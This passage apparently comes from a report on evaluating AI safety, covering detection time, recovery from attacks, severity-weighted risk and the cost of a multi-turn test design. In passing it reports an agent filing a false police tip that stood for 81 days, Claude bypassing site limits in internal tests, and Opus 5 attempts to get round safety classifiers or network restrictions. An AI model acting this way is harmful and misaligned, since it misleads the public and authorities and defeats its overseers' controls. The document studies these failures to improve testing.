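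A false tip is reversible in principle, but the police can delete it only after someone finds it. Recovery time therefore includes detection, which took 72 of the 81 days here.

The average number of harmful effects that are undiscovered or uncorrected at any time equals the rate at which they occur multiplied by how long each lasts on average. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent sends one false report every 100 days.

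| Invented policy | Reports per day | Days each report stands | Average number standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 | 81 | 0.81 |
| Halve the onset rate | 0.005 | 81 | 0.41 |
| Detect within one day, then take nine days to notify | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |

If the harm comes from reports that stay uncorrected, faster detection reduces it much more than halving the onset rate does. But if an officer might act on a tip within an hour, a one-day delay in detection is too long, and preventing the submission matters more.

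Anthropic's response mostly addressed prevention. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so the tests can't affect real websites whatever the model's onset rate. Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Neither measure would shorten the time to detection for agents that customers run on the live web.

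We can't estimate how often this happens from one incident. Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports to classify causes, not to estimate rates, unless the number of runs is also known. One false tip in a thousand runs would justify a very different decision from one in a hundred million. The number of runs also matters when the rate is very low, because a low rate can still produce many incidents. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of Opus 5's monitored completions. In a hypothetical service with ten million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 attempts daily.

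### When one score is enough

One score is enough when the other measurements couldn't change the decision. In the simplest case, the model answers each user once, mistakes are minor, and nobody gains from retrying. For example, a developer choosing between two models that sort customer emails can compare their average error rates.

A single score can also be enough to reject a model. If an attacker's first attempt succeeds against 40% of targets and each success could empty a bank account, the developer can reject the model without measuring how quickly it returns to good behaviour. Approving a model on one score is riskier, because the model may fail on a property that wasn't measured.

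For long conversations, the odds rule shows when a recovery test is unnecessary. Suppose one model has a tenth of another's onset rate. It will have fewer unsafe turns in the long run unless its chance of return is also less than a tenth of the other's. If earlier tests make such a large difference in recovery implausible, the onset rates are enough to choose between the models. If the onset rates differ only by a factor of two, a difference in recovery could easily reverse the ranking.

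One run per prompt can be enough to measure how a model usually behaves. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label from a single run matched the label from repeated runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. The temperature 0 result is useful only if the product also runs at temperature 0.

Severity is another reason to distrust a single average. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as

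risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake in 1% of runs and another makes a $100,000 mistake in 0.01% of runs. The second fails a hundred times less often, but its expected cost per run is $10, compared with 10 cents for the first. Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A test with a few hundred runs would probably miss the costly failure, so the evaluator has to estimate severity from what the agent has permission to do. Jamshidi and colleagues score the spread and the worst outcomes of multi-round conversations because averages can hide rare, serious failures.

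### What a minimal three-part report costs

A minimal report contains the attack success rate, the undisturbed failure rate, the disagreement between two undisturbed runs, and the share of failures from which the model recovers within a stated number of turns. Suppose an evaluator has 300 conversations, attacks the model at turn three and follows the results to turn ten. Measuring only attack success would take 300 runs of three replies each, or 900 replies. Running each conversation to turn ten twice undisturbed and once with the attack would take 900 runs and 9,000 replies.

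The evaluator can avoid generating more than half of those replies by stopping most conversations at turn three. If the attack succeeds in 12% of the conversations, 36 need to continue past that turn. The evaluator should also continue 36 randomly chosen conversations in which the attack didn't succeed, to catch delayed failures, along with the matching undisturbed runs for both groups.

| Part of the invented test | Runs | Replies |
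|---|---|---|
| Two undisturbed arms to turn three | 600 | 1,800 |
| One attacked arm to turn three | 300 | 900 |
| Follow 72 conversations in all three arms to turn ten | No new runs | 1,512 |
| Second attacked arm to turn three, if attackers can retry | 300 | 900 |
| Total | 1,200 | 5,112 |

The second attacked arm distinguishes models like A from models like B. With a 12% failure rate, two attacked runs would disagree on about 21% of prompts if every prompt had the same chance of failing, and on none if the same prompts always failed. Prompts where a failure would be serious still need at least 29 runs each. For 20 such prompts, which already have two undisturbed runs each, that adds 540 runs.

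This design measures resistance fairly well and recovery poorly. The 95% margin of error on the 12% attack success rate is about four percentage points. If half of the 36 failed conversations return to safe replies, the margin on that 50% recovery rate is about 16 points. Halving that margin would require four times as many failures, and therefore about 1,200 attacked conversations.

Recovery is harder to measure in more resistant models because they fail less often. If an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, the evaluator needs about 3,600 attacked conversations to obtain 36 failures. A stronger attack would produce failures faster, but the model may recover differently from it. The evaluator could instead insert an unsafe reply into the conversation as though the model had written it, then see whether the model continues in the same way. A hundred such insertions would estimate the recovery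 rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, however resistant the model is. Because the model may recover differently from a planted mistake than from its own, the evaluator should compare the result with recovery from whatever natural failures are available.

Pan and colleagues argue that developers should retest the affected parts whenever they change a model, prompt, tool or policy, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. A developer who updates a product every week can't repeat 5,000 replies by hand. They can automate the undisturbed and attacked arms for each update, and repeat the recovery test when the model, the memory system or the agent's permissions change.
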